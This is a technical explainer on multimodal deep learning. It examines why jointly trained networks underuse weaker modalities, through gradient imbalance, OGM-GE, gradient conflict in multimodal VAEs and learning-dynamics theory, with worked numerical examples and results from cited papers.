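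A cleaner test of the 2020 explanation would separate the two changes. One network would use only the joint loss, with a lower learning rate for the audio encoder. Another would use the joint and RGB losses but keep the audio encoder's signal at full strength. If the first network recovered most of the gain, the drop would more likely be due to the rate of overfitting, and if the second did, to an undertrained RGB encoder. The 2020 paper reports neither experiment.

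### Learning quickly and generalising well

In the 2020 explanation, "rate" means how much a modality overfits for each unit of useful learning, not how many epochs the learning takes. These invented figures show the difference.

| Encoder | Epochs to reach lowest validation loss | G | O | OGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 30 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

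Modality B generalises as well as modality A but takes six times as long, while modality C is as fast as A but mostly memorises the training data. Combining A with B in one network would cause a timing problem, and combining A with C would cause an overfitting problem.

Offline Gradient-Blending would give A and B the same weight, because it uses only the totals for the whole run. The online version responds to speed. If B completes a fifth of its learning in the first five epochs, its G is 0.4 and its O is 0.08. Its G/O² is then 62.5, compared with 12.5 for A, so B gets five times the weight. The online version's 1.1-point advantage over the offline one on Kinetics could therefore come from differences in speed, overfitting, or both.

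Later papers often merge differences in overfitting with differences in learning speed. *MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) cites the 2020 paper for differences in both "convergence rates and generalization performance". *MOSAIC* (2026) attributes different rates of overfitting to greedy learning, a concept about which modality the network learns first. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) incorrectly credits the 2020 paper with showing that the faster-learning modality dominates the gradient. Wang and colleagues measured overfitting and based their remedy on it. *Modality-Aware SAM* (2025) separates the two more clearly, using "uncoordinated convergence" for modalities that learn at different speeds and measuring the gap between training and validation accuracy separately.

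The confusion matters because a slow modality needs more training, while one that overfits needs less. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) makes a related criticism of several methods for balancing modalities, which judge a modality's contribution by how well the network fits the training data with it. A modality that is quick to fit may contribute little to correct predictions on new data. Gradient-Blending avoids this mistake because it measures validation loss.

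When Kaffeza and colleagues adapted three of the methods to use a small held-out set, the estimates of each modality's contribution became steadier, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

Giving each modality its own stopping point directly tests whether one schedule can suit them all. One method stops training an encoder when its validation performance levels off and lets the rest of the network continue. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout compared this with Gradient-Blending and several other methods, trying 80 combinations of settings for each method. With concatenated features, separate stopping raised the F1 score on film genres from 63.3 to 64.4, and Gradient-Blending raised it to 64.3. Both methods gained about nine points on CREMA-D. On two datasets where naive training already scored above 98%, separate stopping changed the result by between −0.1 and +0.6 points.

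This is some of the better evidence that a shared schedule does harm. It still doesn't show which of the two problems is responsible, because stopping one encoder early limits its memorising and also gives a slower encoder time to catch up.

The Kinetics-Sounds results suggest that undertraining is at least part of the problem. In Wei and Hu's experiments, a video network trained alone scored 49.2%. The video encoder from a jointly trained network, tested by itself, scored 35.5% after naive joint training, 40.6% with equally weighted losses and 41.4% with Gradient-Blending. Even with the OGR weights and its own loss, the video encoder scored almost eight points lower than the network trained without audio.

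## Do gradients favour one modality during training?

If a video encoder stays undertrained even when it has its own loss, the gradients it receives from joint training may be the cause. Peng and colleagues argued in 2022 that the modality that fits the labels first reduces the error the other modality needs to learn from, a problem called gradient imbalance. In the same year, Javaloy and colleagues argued that different modalities in generative models can produce conflicting updates to the weights they share, which is called gradient conflict.

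Later papers often do not distinguish gradients that are too small from gradients that conflict. For example, Wei and colleagues use the term "optimization conflict" for a gradient that is too small in their 2025 paper on disentangled gradients. An encoder that gets too little signal needs a different remedy from a layer that gets contradictory signals.

### One error signal for both encoders

Gradient descent starts from how the loss changes with each class score. For the cross-entropy loss, this is

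output residual = predicted probabilities − correct answer

where the correct answer is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The drumming clip in the first section had probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so its residual is −0.09, 0.045 and 0.045. Training raises the drumming score and lowers the other two in proportion to these numbers.

In a late-fusion network whose scores are V·v + A·a + b, the chain rule gives the signal that reaches each feature vector:

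signal to the video features = Vᵀ × residual

signal to the audio features = Aᵀ × residual

The symbol ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a block of weights. For each feature, the product adds up the residuals of all the classes, each multiplied by the weight that links the feature to that class. Backpropagation then carries each encoder's signal back through that encoder's own layers. The video affects the audio encoder's update only through the residual, which depends on the combined scores. The audio encoder therefore gets no separate feedback on how well the model would have classified the clip from sound alone.

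Suppose there are only two classes, drumming and mowing, and the clip shows drumming. The size of the residual then depends only on drumming's lead, the amount by which its score exceeds mowing's. If the video gives drumming a lead of 3 and the audio gives it no lead, the network assigns drumming a probability of 0.953, and the size of the residual is 0.047. An audio-only network with no lead would assign drumming a probability of 0.5, and the size of its residual would be 0.5. The audio encoder therefore gets less than a tenth of the training signal it would get alone, even though it has learned nothing useful about this clip.

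| Video's lead | Audio's lead | Residual in the joint network | Residual with video alone | Residual with audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.269 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.731 |

At the start of training, neither modality fits the data better than the other, and both encoders receive large gradients. Once the video encoder fits most clips, the residual on those clips is close to zero, so the audio encoder learns mainly from the clips that the video encoder gets wrong.

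The two encoders share a residual, but their gradients can still differ because each signal also depends on that modality's own classifier weights. If V grows while A stays small, the same residual produces larger updates for the video encoder. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning*, found a similar pattern on CMU-MOSI, a dataset of opinion clips that Rheude and colleagues also used. During training, the text encoder's gradient grew quickly, while those of the audio and video encoders stayed roughly flat. The task was to predict a number, so the softmax formula does not apply exactly, but the stronger modality still received the larger updates.

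### Slowing the stronger encoder

Peng and colleagues designed a method to stop the stronger modality from running ahead. They call it on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalisation enhancement, or OGM-GE. For each batch of training clips, it has four steps:

1. Estimate how well each modality does alone. For the video, take the softmax of V·v + b/2 and read off the probability of the correct class. For the audio, do the same with A·a + b/2.
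2. Add up these probabilities over the batch and divide the video's total by the audio's. The result is the video's discrepancy ratio, and the audio's ratio is its reciprocal.
3. For the modality whose ratio is above 1, compute the coefficient 1 − tanh(α × ratio). For the other modality, the coefficient is 1. The function tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a setting that the researcher tunes on held-out clips.
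4. Multiply each encoder's gradient by its coefficient, add random noise, and update the weights.

In the example, the probabilities are 0.953 for video and 0.5 for audio, so if every clip in the batch looked like this one, the video's ratio would be 1.91. With α at 0.5, the coefficient is 1 − tanh(0.953) = 0.26, which shrinks the video encoder's update to about a quarter of its usual size. The audio encoder's update is still computed from a residual of 0.047 and does not change, so the method does not directly help the audio encoder at this step.

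The audio encoder benefits later in training. Because the video encoder learns more slowly, its lead takes longer to grow and the residual stays large for longer. If the video's lead had reached only 1 by this point, the residual would be 0.27, and the audio encoder would be getting nearly six times as much signal.

With α at 0.5, the formula leaves the update unchanged at a ratio of exactly 1 but scales it by 0.53 at a ratio of 1.01, so a tiny advantage nearly halves an encoder's update. The longer journal version, *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, changes the coefficient to 1 − α × tanh(ratio − 1), which removes the jump. For the same batch, the new coefficient would scale the video's update by 0.64.

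Peng and colleagues add noise to restore the randomness lost when a gradient is scaled down. A batch is a random sample of the training clips, so its gradient differs randomly from the gradient over all of them, and earlier research had linked this randomness to better accuracy on new data. Multiplying a gradient by 0.26 also shrinks the variance of its randomness to about 0.07 of the original. The added noise has the same covariance as the ordinary batch noise, so it brings the video encoder's noise variance to 1.07 times the original. It also doubles the variance for the audio encoder, whose gradient had not been scaled down.

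### Results on three datasets

Most of the experiments used small encoders trained from scratch. For CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech, the video encoder received a single frame from each clip.

| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 52.5 | – | 44.3 |
| Video alone | 41.9 | – | 31.0 |
| Naive joint, concatenation | 51.7 | 59.8 | 49.1 |
| Gradient-Blending | 56.8 | 62.2 | – |
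| Slowing only (OGM) | 59.0 | 61.1 | – |
| Slowing and noise (OGM-GE) | 61.9 | 62.3 | 50.6 |

On CREMA-D the joint network scored 0.8 points below audio alone. That is a difference of six clips in a test set of 744, which could easily be due to chance. The gain from OGM-GE is about 76 clips.

VGGSound is the more informative case for the theory. The joint network beat audio alone by 4.8 points, but probes had shown damage to its encoders, especially the video one. This pattern would be expected if sound, the stronger modality, had taken most of the error signal. OGM-GE improved both encoders, the video one by more, and raised the network's accuracy by 1.5 points.

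Gradient imbalance thus explains claim (b), that encoders trained jointly are worse than encoders trained alone, more directly than it explains claim (a). An undertrained weaker encoder adds less than it could, but the joint model does worse than the stronger modality alone only if the stronger encoder also gets worse or the classifier gives the weaker features too much weight.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that OGM-GE only partly solves the problem. Even with it, the modalities inside the joint network did not do better than the best unimodal model. They suggest that changing the optimisation alone may not be enough, and that the fusion method or the architecture may need to change too.

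### How much of the gain came from the noise?

One experiment in the 2022 paper complicates its explanation. Peng and colleagues added the noise to a naive joint network without slowing either encoder, and accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.2% on CREMA-D and from 49.1% to 50.3% on VGGSound. Noise alone produced more than four-fifths of the combined method's gain on CREMA-D and a similar share on VGGSound. Slowing the stronger encoder without noise also produced most of the gain on CREMA-D. The two effects overlap heavily, since using both adds only 1.7 points over noise alone on that dataset.

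The noise doesn't depend on which modality is ahead, so its success is not evidence of gradient imbalance. A simpler explanation is that the network, trained on about 6,700 clips, was overfitting and almost any disturbance helped. The effect of batch size is consistent with this explanation. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, and the naive network scored 51.8% with batches of 64 clips and 48.6% with batches of 256. The journal version also reports higher training loss under modulation and suggests that modulation may keep networks from memorising the training clips.

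Other results in the journal version are harder to explain by regularisation in general. Ordinary dropout, which blanks individual features at random, did not help on CREMA-D (66.5% against 66.9% without it) or on Kinetics-Sounds (62.8% against 63.0%). Dropping whole modalities at random raised the scores to 69.9% and 65.9%. A new variant, on-the-fly prediction modulation, drops only the stronger modality, more often the further ahead it is, and reached 75.1% and 67.0%.

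Gradient imbalance predicts this ordering. Removing the video from the example clip raises the audio's residual from 0.047 back to 0.5, so the audio encoder learns from that clip as if it were training alone. Blanking a few random features changes the residual much less.

### Stronger baselines, smaller gains

A weak baseline is easier to improve than a strong one. The naive joint network scored 51.7% on CREMA-D in 2022, but 66.9% in the journal version, with batches of 32 clips. Audio alone scored 61.4% in that version, so the joint network, which had earlier done slightly worse than audio on this dataset, now beat it by 5.5 points. Slowing the stronger encoder, again with added noise, still raised the joint score by 7.7 points, to 74.6%.

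The results varied with the type of fusion. With a simple sum of scores, the joint network still scored below audio alone on CREMA-D (60.8% against 61.4%), and modulation raised it to 63.4%. On UCF-101, the human-action dataset, a network that used one modality to rescale the other's features scored 75.2%, against 77.2% for colour frames alone. Modulation recovered only half a point of that drop, so gradient imbalance alone cannot explain it.

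Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, re-ran OGM-GE with five random starts per method. On CREMA-D with one video frame, OGM-GE scored 62.5%, close to the 61.9% reported in the original 2022 paper. But their naive network scored 60.3%, so the gain was 2.2 points, compared with 10.2 in the original. Most of the original gain came from comparing OGM-GE with a naive network that scored so low.

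With three frames per clip, the naive network scored 61.6% and OGM-GE 69.1%, a gain of 7.5 points. If imbalance were all that mattered, we would expect a larger gain with one frame, where the video is weaker and the audio further ahead. Perhaps a single frame of an actor's face adds too little information for learning it to help much.

On other datasets the effect was smaller and sometimes negative.

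| Dataset | Probe gap between modalities | Naive joint | OGM-GE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, three frames | 0.268 | 61.6 | 69.1 | +7.5 |
| CMU-MOSI | 0.222 | 72.4 | 72.7 | +0.3 |
| CH-SIMS | 0.178 | 70.4 | 72.5 | +2.1 |
| Twitter15 | 0.150 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 |
| Sarcasm | 0.076 | 82.4 | 81.8 | −0.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 0.038 | 79.1 | 77.3 | −1.8 |
| AVE | 0.017 | 86.5 | 87.0 | +0.4 |

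The probe gap is the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest encoders at the end of naive training, measured with linear probes on the training data. Twitter15 and Sarcasm pair posts with images, and AVE consists of short videos of events that are both visible and audible. Slowing one encoder tended to help when the gap was large and hurt when it was small, as the theory predicts. CMU-MOSI is an exception, with the second-largest gap but almost no gain from the method. Text alone is nearly as good as all the inputs on that dataset, so the other encoders had little to learn, however much signal they got.

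A researcher therefore cannot tell from the size of the gap whether an encoder is undertrained or its modality contains less information. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which boosts the gradient of the weaker encoder.

### Why not boost the weaker encoder?

The journal version tried to give the weaker encoder more signal by multiplying its gradient by a number greater than 1, leaving the stronger encoder alone. This raised the score from 66.9% to 67.2% on CREMA-D and from 63.0% to 63.9% on Kinetics-Sounds, but the stronger modality kept its large lead throughout training. Slowing the stronger encoder instead gave 74.6% on CREMA-D and 65.4% on Kinetics-Sounds.

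Vo and colleagues blame the way earlier methods decided how much to boost. Those methods estimated each modality's progress from the joint network's predictions or losses, which the stronger modality dominates. Vo and colleagues instead train a small linear probe on each encoder's features, without letting the probe's gradient reach the encoder, and boost the encoder whose probe is less accurate. By itself, this method raised accuracy on CREMA-D only from 60.3% to 60.5% with one frame and from 61.6% to 62.7% with three.

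The shared residual suggests two other reasons, one of which is that the boost was too small. In the two-class example, the audio encoder would need its signal multiplied by more than ten to match what it would get alone, but the boost in those runs was at most 1.5.

The video's lead also affects which clips the audio encoder learns from. Suppose the video has a lead of 3 on one clip and no lead on another, and the audio has no lead on either. The residuals are 0.047 and 0.5, so the audio encoder learns about ten times as much from the clip that the video cannot classify. Doubling the audio encoder's gradient doubles what it learns from both clips, so it still learns mostly from clips that the video cannot classify, which may be few or unusual. Slowing the video encoder's training changes the proportion, because it keeps the video's lead small on the easy clips too.

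Combining slowing and boosting worked better on three-frame CREMA-D, reaching 71.5%. In probes, the weaker encoder gained 9.4 points over naive training, while the stronger one lost only 0.8. But on AVE, with encoders trained from scratch on about 4,000 clips, the combination scored 4.6 points below the naive network. Boosting alone gained 0.4 points there, so Vo and colleagues attribute the drop to slowing. Both encoders were still undertrained, and slowing either one hurt performance.

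### A test from Adam

The Adam optimiser can help show whether small gradients are what hold back a weaker encoder. Adam scales its steps so that an encoder still learns about as fast when all its gradients shrink. If small gradients were the weaker encoder's only problem, it should therefore do much better with Adam.

On Kinetics, by contrast, adding sound hurt accuracy more with Adam than with plain gradient descent, so small gradients can't be the whole explanation for the drop. But Adam doesn't change the mix of clips an encoder learns from, so it would not fix the problem of learning mainly from clips that the other modality gets wrong.

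Adam also cancels most of the slowing that OGM-GE applies to the stronger encoder, an effect Vo and colleagues describe for gradient scaling in general. In Peng and colleagues' 2022 experiments, OGM-GE added 4.9 points with Adam and 10.2 with stochastic gradient descent on CREMA-D, 1.5 and 3.3 on Kinetics-Sounds, and 0.9 and 1.5 on VGGSound. They present this as a sign that the method adapts to different optimisers. Since Adam undoes a steady slowing, the gains with Adam may come more from the noise that OGM-GE adds.

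### Why the stronger encoder suffers too

Peng and colleagues describe gradient imbalance as a problem for the weaker modality. However, in their VGGSound probes, the audio encoder also did worse than it did when trained alone, even though audio dominates training and should therefore get enough gradient signal.

Wei and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradient that an encoder receives in a joint network with the one it would receive alone with the same weights. In the softmax, the other modality multiplies the term for each wrong class by e to the power of its score for that class minus its score for the right one. If the other modality favours the right class, these factors are all less than 1, so the probability of the right class rises and the residual shrinks. In the third row of the two-class table, an audio lead of only 1 cuts the video's residual from 0.047 to 0.018. Each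 encoder therefore reduces the gradient that the other receives, and the stronger one causes the larger reduction.

On CREMA-D, the audio encoder, which was the stronger one, received a smaller gradient from the joint loss than from a unimodal loss, and the difference grew in the middle of training.

The inequality from Wei and colleagues holds only when the other modality favours the right class, though they state it without this condition. When the audio favours mowing, as in the last row of the table, the video encoder's residual is 0.119, more than twice what it would be with video alone. The condition probably holds for most training clips late in training, when joint networks fit nearly all of them, and for fewer clips early on.

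A small gradient is a problem only if an encoder has learned too little by the time the gradient shrinks. A unimodal network's residual also shrinks almost to nothing once the network fits its training clips. In the 2021 experiment on VGGSound, the joint network fitted almost all its training clips, so its residual was close to zero before the video encoder had learned most of what a video-only network learns.

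### Gradient conflict in generative models

The idea of gradient conflict comes from work on variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that turns an example into a short list of random numbers, the latent variables, and a decoder that turns them back into the example. Training maximises the log-probability that the decoder gives the original example, minus a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard distribution. For a picture with a caption, the usual model adds up one term for each part:

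log-probability of the example = log-probability of the picture + log-probability of the caption

Both terms depend on the same latent variables and usually on some of the same decoder layers. If one term has much larger gradients, the shared layers mostly learn to reproduce its part of the example.

Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with tables of mixed data in *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs*. A table might record people's heights, from 1.5 to 2 metres, and their incomes, up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose the decoder is off by 0.1 for height and by 10,000 for income. If it models both with a normal distribution of variance 1, the gradients for the two predictions have magnitudes of 0.1 and 10,000, so the shared weights will respond almost entirely to income.

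To stop a few columns from dominating, they rescale each numerical column in every batch to have mean 0 and variance 1, and reverse the rescaling at the output. They test this by deleting 20% of the entries in several tables and measuring how well the model fills in the missing numbers.

| Table | Error without rescaling | Error with rescaling | Error from filling in the column average |
|---|---|---|---|
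| Adult (census records) | 0.210 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| Wine | 0.165 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Spam | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Default Credit | infinite | 0.043 | 0.056 |

Without rescaling, the model did worse on every table than filling in the average. On Default Credit, its gradients became infinite. These results support the hypothesis only indirectly, because rescaling also prevents numerical errors and speeds up training, as Nazabal and colleagues note.

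Javaloy and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a general account of modality collapse in VAEs, counting each column of a table as a modality. Let y be the output of the last layer that all the modalities share, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the directions in which each modality's term would move y. Then

gradient for the shared weights = (effect of the weights on y) × (g₁ + g₂ + … )

Training updates the shared weights using only the sum of the picture's and caption's gradients. Suppose y has two entries, the picture's gradient is (10, 0) and the caption's is (−1, 1). The sum is (9, 1). A small step in that direction changes the picture's log-probability in proportion to 10 × 9 = 90 and the caption's in proportion to −9 + 1 = −8, so the picture's rises and the caption's falls.

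Part of the problem is the difference in size between the gradients. If we scale both to length 1, their sum is (0.29, 0.71), and a step in that direction improves both terms, the picture term about seven times as much as the caption term. Direction matters too, because the two gradients partly oppose each other. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which gives (5, 5) and (0, 1) here. A step along their sum, (5, 6), also improves both terms, but it improves the picture term 50 times as much.

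Javaloy and colleagues call a part of a network where gradients from different modalities can conflict an impartiality block. In such a block, a shared quantity feeds into a separate calculation for each modality, and the results merge into one total. During training, the gradients from those calculations add up at the shared quantity. A VAE with three modalities and a separate encoder and decoder for each has nine of these blocks, because conflict can also arise when the encoders must produce interchangeable latent variables and when each decoder must learn from all of these variables.

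Their correction changes the gradients inside each block in two steps. The local step rescales each modality's gradient according to its number of dimensions, so that a picture with thousands of pixels does not outweigh a one-word caption. The global step applies a method from multitask learning (training one network on several tasks) to the gradients that meet at the shared quantity. The method may rescale these gradients, as in the example, or change their directions, as PCGrad does. No method was best everywhere, so they chose among them by cross-validation.

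### Did correcting the conflict prevent the collapse?

On nine tables of mixed data and four kinds of VAE, the correction significantly lowered the reconstruction error in 30 of 36 cases. It also helped the model of Nazabal and colleagues, reducing its error on the Adult dataset from 0.127 to 0.081. That model already rescales its columns, so rescaling had evidently not removed all the competition.

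The breakdown by data type is the best evidence that gradient size was responsible. Javaloy and colleagues estimated informally how large the gradients of each type should be once the model fits the data. Counts, which they modelled with a Poisson distribution, should have by far the largest gradients, because the expected squared gradient grows with the size of the counts and some counts in Adult reach 100. Categories should have the smallest, so correcting the conflict should help categories most and counts least.

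| Type of data | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.158 | 0.065 |
| Positive numbers (log-normal) | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary numbers (normal) | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Counts (Poisson) | 0.058 | 0.083 |

The results follow the predicted order, and counts got worse, as one would expect if they had been getting more than their share of the gradient. The problem can also occur without different types of data. On three tables where every column used a normal distribution, the correction still reduced the error, in one case from 0.109 to 0.068.

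Javaloy and colleagues then tested images and text, using sets of three matching items: a handwritten digit, a photograph of the same digit from a house number, and the digit's name as text. They trained three published VAE designs with an objective that earlier researchers had found especially prone to collapse. Both the corrected and the uncorrected models used the local step, so any improvement came from the global step. To see whether a model had neglected a modality, they gave it a single item to reproduce and used a separate classifier to check whether the result still showed the right digit.

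| Model | Correction | Handwritten digit | House number | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | no | 82.1 | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| MVAE | yes | 87.6 | 12.5 | 78.9 |
| MMVAE | no | 95.9 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| MMVAE | yes | 95.9 | 58.2 | 88.7 |
| MoPoE | no | 92.3 | 11.6 | 69.1 |
| MoPoE | yes | 91.0 | 12.0 | 83.8 |

The correction recovered the text modality in all three models, but accuracy on house numbers stayed close to chance (10%) in two of them. In the MoPoE model, it also reduced the accuracy of generating a house number from a handwritten digit from 41.9% to 28.2%. So conflicting gradients explain some of the collapse in these models, but a large part remains unexplained.

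The corrected models also had more room for tuning in this comparison, because only they could choose among multitask methods. The corrections increased computing time modestly. Training the MMVAE model took about 12 hours with all nine corrections, up from about 10.

### Separate encoders cannot conflict in this way

In a VAE, the objective has a term for each modality, and these terms send gradients into the same weights. A late-fusion classifier has only one loss, and its encoders share no weights. The video encoder receives gradients only through the video features, so they cannot conflict with gradients from the audio features, and PCGrad would have nothing to remove. An encoder in such a network can still receive too little gradient to learn well, but another modality cannot push its weights in the wrong direction, as the picture did to the caption.

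Classifiers and VAEs also have different training objectives. If the label is easy to predict from the pictures, a classifier's loss provides little gradient for learning more from the sound, whereas a VAE's loss increases with every caption error, however good its pictures are.

Modalities can conflict in a classifier wherever they share weights, as in early fusion or in the fully connected layers that Wang and colleagues placed after their encoders. Guo and colleagues looked for this conflict on CMU-MOSI by comparing each modality's own gradient with the gradient of the fused prediction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity for text rose during training, while the similarity for audio was below zero, meaning that the fused gradient on balance opposed the audio gradient.

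Some remedies add another possible conflict. With Gradient-Blending, the video encoder receives one gradient from its own loss and another from the joint loss, and these can point in different directions. Wei and Hu designed MMPareto to reconcile them. This conflict is between two losses for a single modality's encoder, so a naive joint network, which has only one loss, does not have it.

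## Why is one modality learned before the other?

The shared residual explains why an encoder learns little once the other encoder fits the labels, but not how the other encoder got ahead. Two theories address this by analyzing training in networks simple enough to solve. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) concluded that the statistics of the data determine which modality a network learns first. Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the random starting weights also matter.

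### How late fusion can stall on one modality

Zhang, Latham and Saxe studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but the extra layers change how it learns that sum. In the smallest late-fusion example, each modality is a single number with two weights of its own:

prediction = a₂ × a₁ × xA + b₂ × b₁ × xB

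The gradient for b₁ is proportional to b₂, and the gradient for b₂ is proportional to b₁. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, however large the error. A network that makes the best use of xA and ignores xB is therefore at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though raising b₁ and b₂ together would lower the loss.

Training starts from small random weights, not exactly zero, so the network eventually leaves the saddle. But it moves slowly near the saddle, and the loss barely changes for a long time. During this period, called the unimodal phase, the network has learned one modality but not yet the other.

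With early fusion, the two inputs share the second weight:

prediction = c × (a × xA + b × xB)

The gradient for b is now proportional to c. Learning xA makes c large, so b immediately gets a full-sized gradient and there is no unimodal saddle. The saddle appears when each modality has at least two layers of its own before fusion.

### How long does the unimodal phase last?

Suppose the inputs xA and xB and the target y all have a mean of zero. Let sA be the average of xA × y over the training data, and let sB be the average of xB × y. While all the weights are tiny, A's weights grow exponentially at rate sA and B's at rate sB, so the network learns the modality with the larger rate first.

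Suppose that is A. Once the network has learned A, part of what B could have explained may already be accounted for, because the inputs can be correlated. B's growth rate changes to

rB = sB − (sA / variance of xA) × c

and the ratio of the two learning times is

time to learn B / time to learn A = 1 + (sA − sB) / rB

The formula is accurate when the starting weights are small and about the same size for both modalities.

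Let y = xA + xB, where xA has a standard deviation of 2 and xB has a standard deviation of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, sA is 4, sB is 1 and rB is 1, so the ratio is 1 + 3/1 = 4. If their correlation is 0.5, c is 1, sA is 5, sB is 2 and rB is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so the ratio is 1 + 3/0.75 = 5. The times in this table assume starting weights of 0.01.

| Correlation | sA | sB | rB | Time to learn A | Time to learn B | Ratio |
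|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 13.3 | 16.8 |

Correlation between the inputs speeds up the learning of A, because A can stand in for B. At a correlation of 0.5, the weight on xA reaches 1.25 during the unimodal phase, although the correct weight is 1. Correlation also leaves B with less to add, so the unimodal phase lengthens sharply as the inputs become nearly identical.

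### The first modality can be the less useful one

Now suppose y = 0.4 × xA + xB, with the same standard deviations and no correlation. Then sA is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and sB is 1, so the network learns A first. But A contributes 0.64 to the total variance of 1.64 in y, and B contributes 1. A network that stopped training during the unimodal phase would leave a variance of 1 unexplained, while a network trained only on B would leave 0.64.

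This happens because sA depends on both the scale of the input and how informative it is. Rescaling both inputs to a standard deviation of 1 would change sA to 0.8 and leave sB at 1, so the network would learn B first. Rescaling is less reliable in a deep network, because the scale of the features inside each encoder also matters.

The example shows that "the network favours the stronger modality" is only a rule of thumb. Gradient descent responds to correlations in the training set, including accidental ones, so a modality that is easy to memorise can be learned first even if it isn't useful on new data. This may have happened on Kinetics, where the audio-only network mostly memorised its training videos.

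### Why the depth of fusion matters

Zhang, Latham and Saxe proved that the unimodal phase lasts longer when fusion occurs at a deeper layer. With earlier fusion, the weights in the layers after fusion grow while the network learns A, so those layers then pass a strong signal back to B's layers. A late-fusion network has no shared layers to strengthen B's signal in this way.

A rough calculation for the uncorrelated example, now with three layers and starting weights of 0.01, shows how much sharing a layer can matter. If every layer is separate, the network needs about 25 units of time to learn A and 100 to learn B, a ratio of 4. If the modalities share the last layer, the network learns B about 4 units after A, and the ratio falls to about 1.15.

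The advantage of intermediate over late fusion on Kinetics points the same way, although the intermediate-fusion network was also smaller.

### When does the network recover?

With plenty of data, a linear network always reaches the best combination of both inputs if it trains for long enough, because the unimodal solution is a saddle point rather than a minimum. In this case the theory predicts a delay but no drop in final performance, unless training stops too early.

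The harm can last when the network has more weights than the data can determine. Suppose each modality is a list of 50 numbers, so the network must learn 100 weights.

- With 10,000 training clips, the data determine all the weights well, and a long unimodal phase only wastes time.
- With 70 clips, the 50 weights for A can fit much of the random noise in the labels before B's weights start to grow. Stopping early leaves B underfitted, and continuing overfits A.
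- With 30 clips, A alone can fit every label exactly. If it does so before B's weights grow, the error is zero and B has nothing left to learn from, so the network never learns it.

This makes the capacity explanation more precise. The number of weights matters only relative to the amount of data, and the damage also depends on the order of learning. An early-fusion network could have just as many weights but no unimodal phase.

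### Do nonlinear networks behave the same way?

The paper's results extend to nonlinear networks only in certain settings. In simulations, networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, followed the linear theory when the target was a weighted sum of the inputs.

In a second, less simple task, the target was an ordinary number plus the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, which depends on whether the two inputs match. Late-fusion ReLU networks learned it reliably, but early-fusion networks could fail when the ordinary number varied a lot. Early fusion removes the unimodal saddle, but it can make it harder to learn from a modality that needs nonlinear features. That may be one reason engineers keep using late fusion despite its slow start.

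### A race between features

Huang and colleagues used a different model of the data. Each class has one feature in each modality, such as the sound of drums and the look of a drum kit. Each input is a sum of a few features of different strengths, plus noise. In most examples, which they call sufficient, the feature of the correct class is the strongest. In a small share, which they call insufficient, features of other classes are stronger, as when a lawnmower is louder than the drums.

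The network uses late fusion. Each encoder is a single layer with a group of neurons for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the outputs of its neurons in both encoders. The classifier has no weights to train.

The paper proves its results for a sufficiently large number of classes, K. The first theorem says that a unimodal network classifies all its training examples correctly and errs on new ones only about as often as they are insufficient. By the second theorem, a joint network also reaches zero training error, but with substantial probability at least one of its encoders has learned its modality badly. The weighted average of errors mentioned earlier comes from a corollary:

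joint error ≈ p₁ × μ₁ + p₂ × μ₂

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of insufficient examples in the two modalities, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins, which add up to about 1. Suppose video is insufficient in 2% of clips and audio in 10%, and video wins 70% of the time. The joint network's error is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, against 2% for video alone. A network that learned both modalities would make almost no errors because, under the model's assumptions, both are rarely insufficient in the same clip.

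The second theorem is weaker than the paper's description of it. It guarantees that a losing encoder has a test error of at least 1/K, which the paper calls almost random guessing. But random guessing among K classes has an expected error of 1 − 1/K. With 400 classes, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.25%, while random guessing would have an error of 99.75%.

### How the starting weights choose the winner

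The competition between modalities starts with the neuron in each encoder that happens to be best aligned with its class's feature. The paper uses a smoothed ReLU whose output, for small inputs, is proportional to the input raised to a power q of at least 3. The alignment therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to the power q − 1. With q = 3, an alignment twice as large grows four times as fast.

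Suppose the signals are equally strong, and the best audio neuron starts at 0.012 and the best video neuron at 0.010. When audio reaches 1, video has only reached 0.057. If both neurons start ten times smaller, video is at just 0.006 when audio reaches 1. Once the leading modality's neurons are large, the loss falls quickly, and the other modality's neurons stay near their starting values until training has almost finished.

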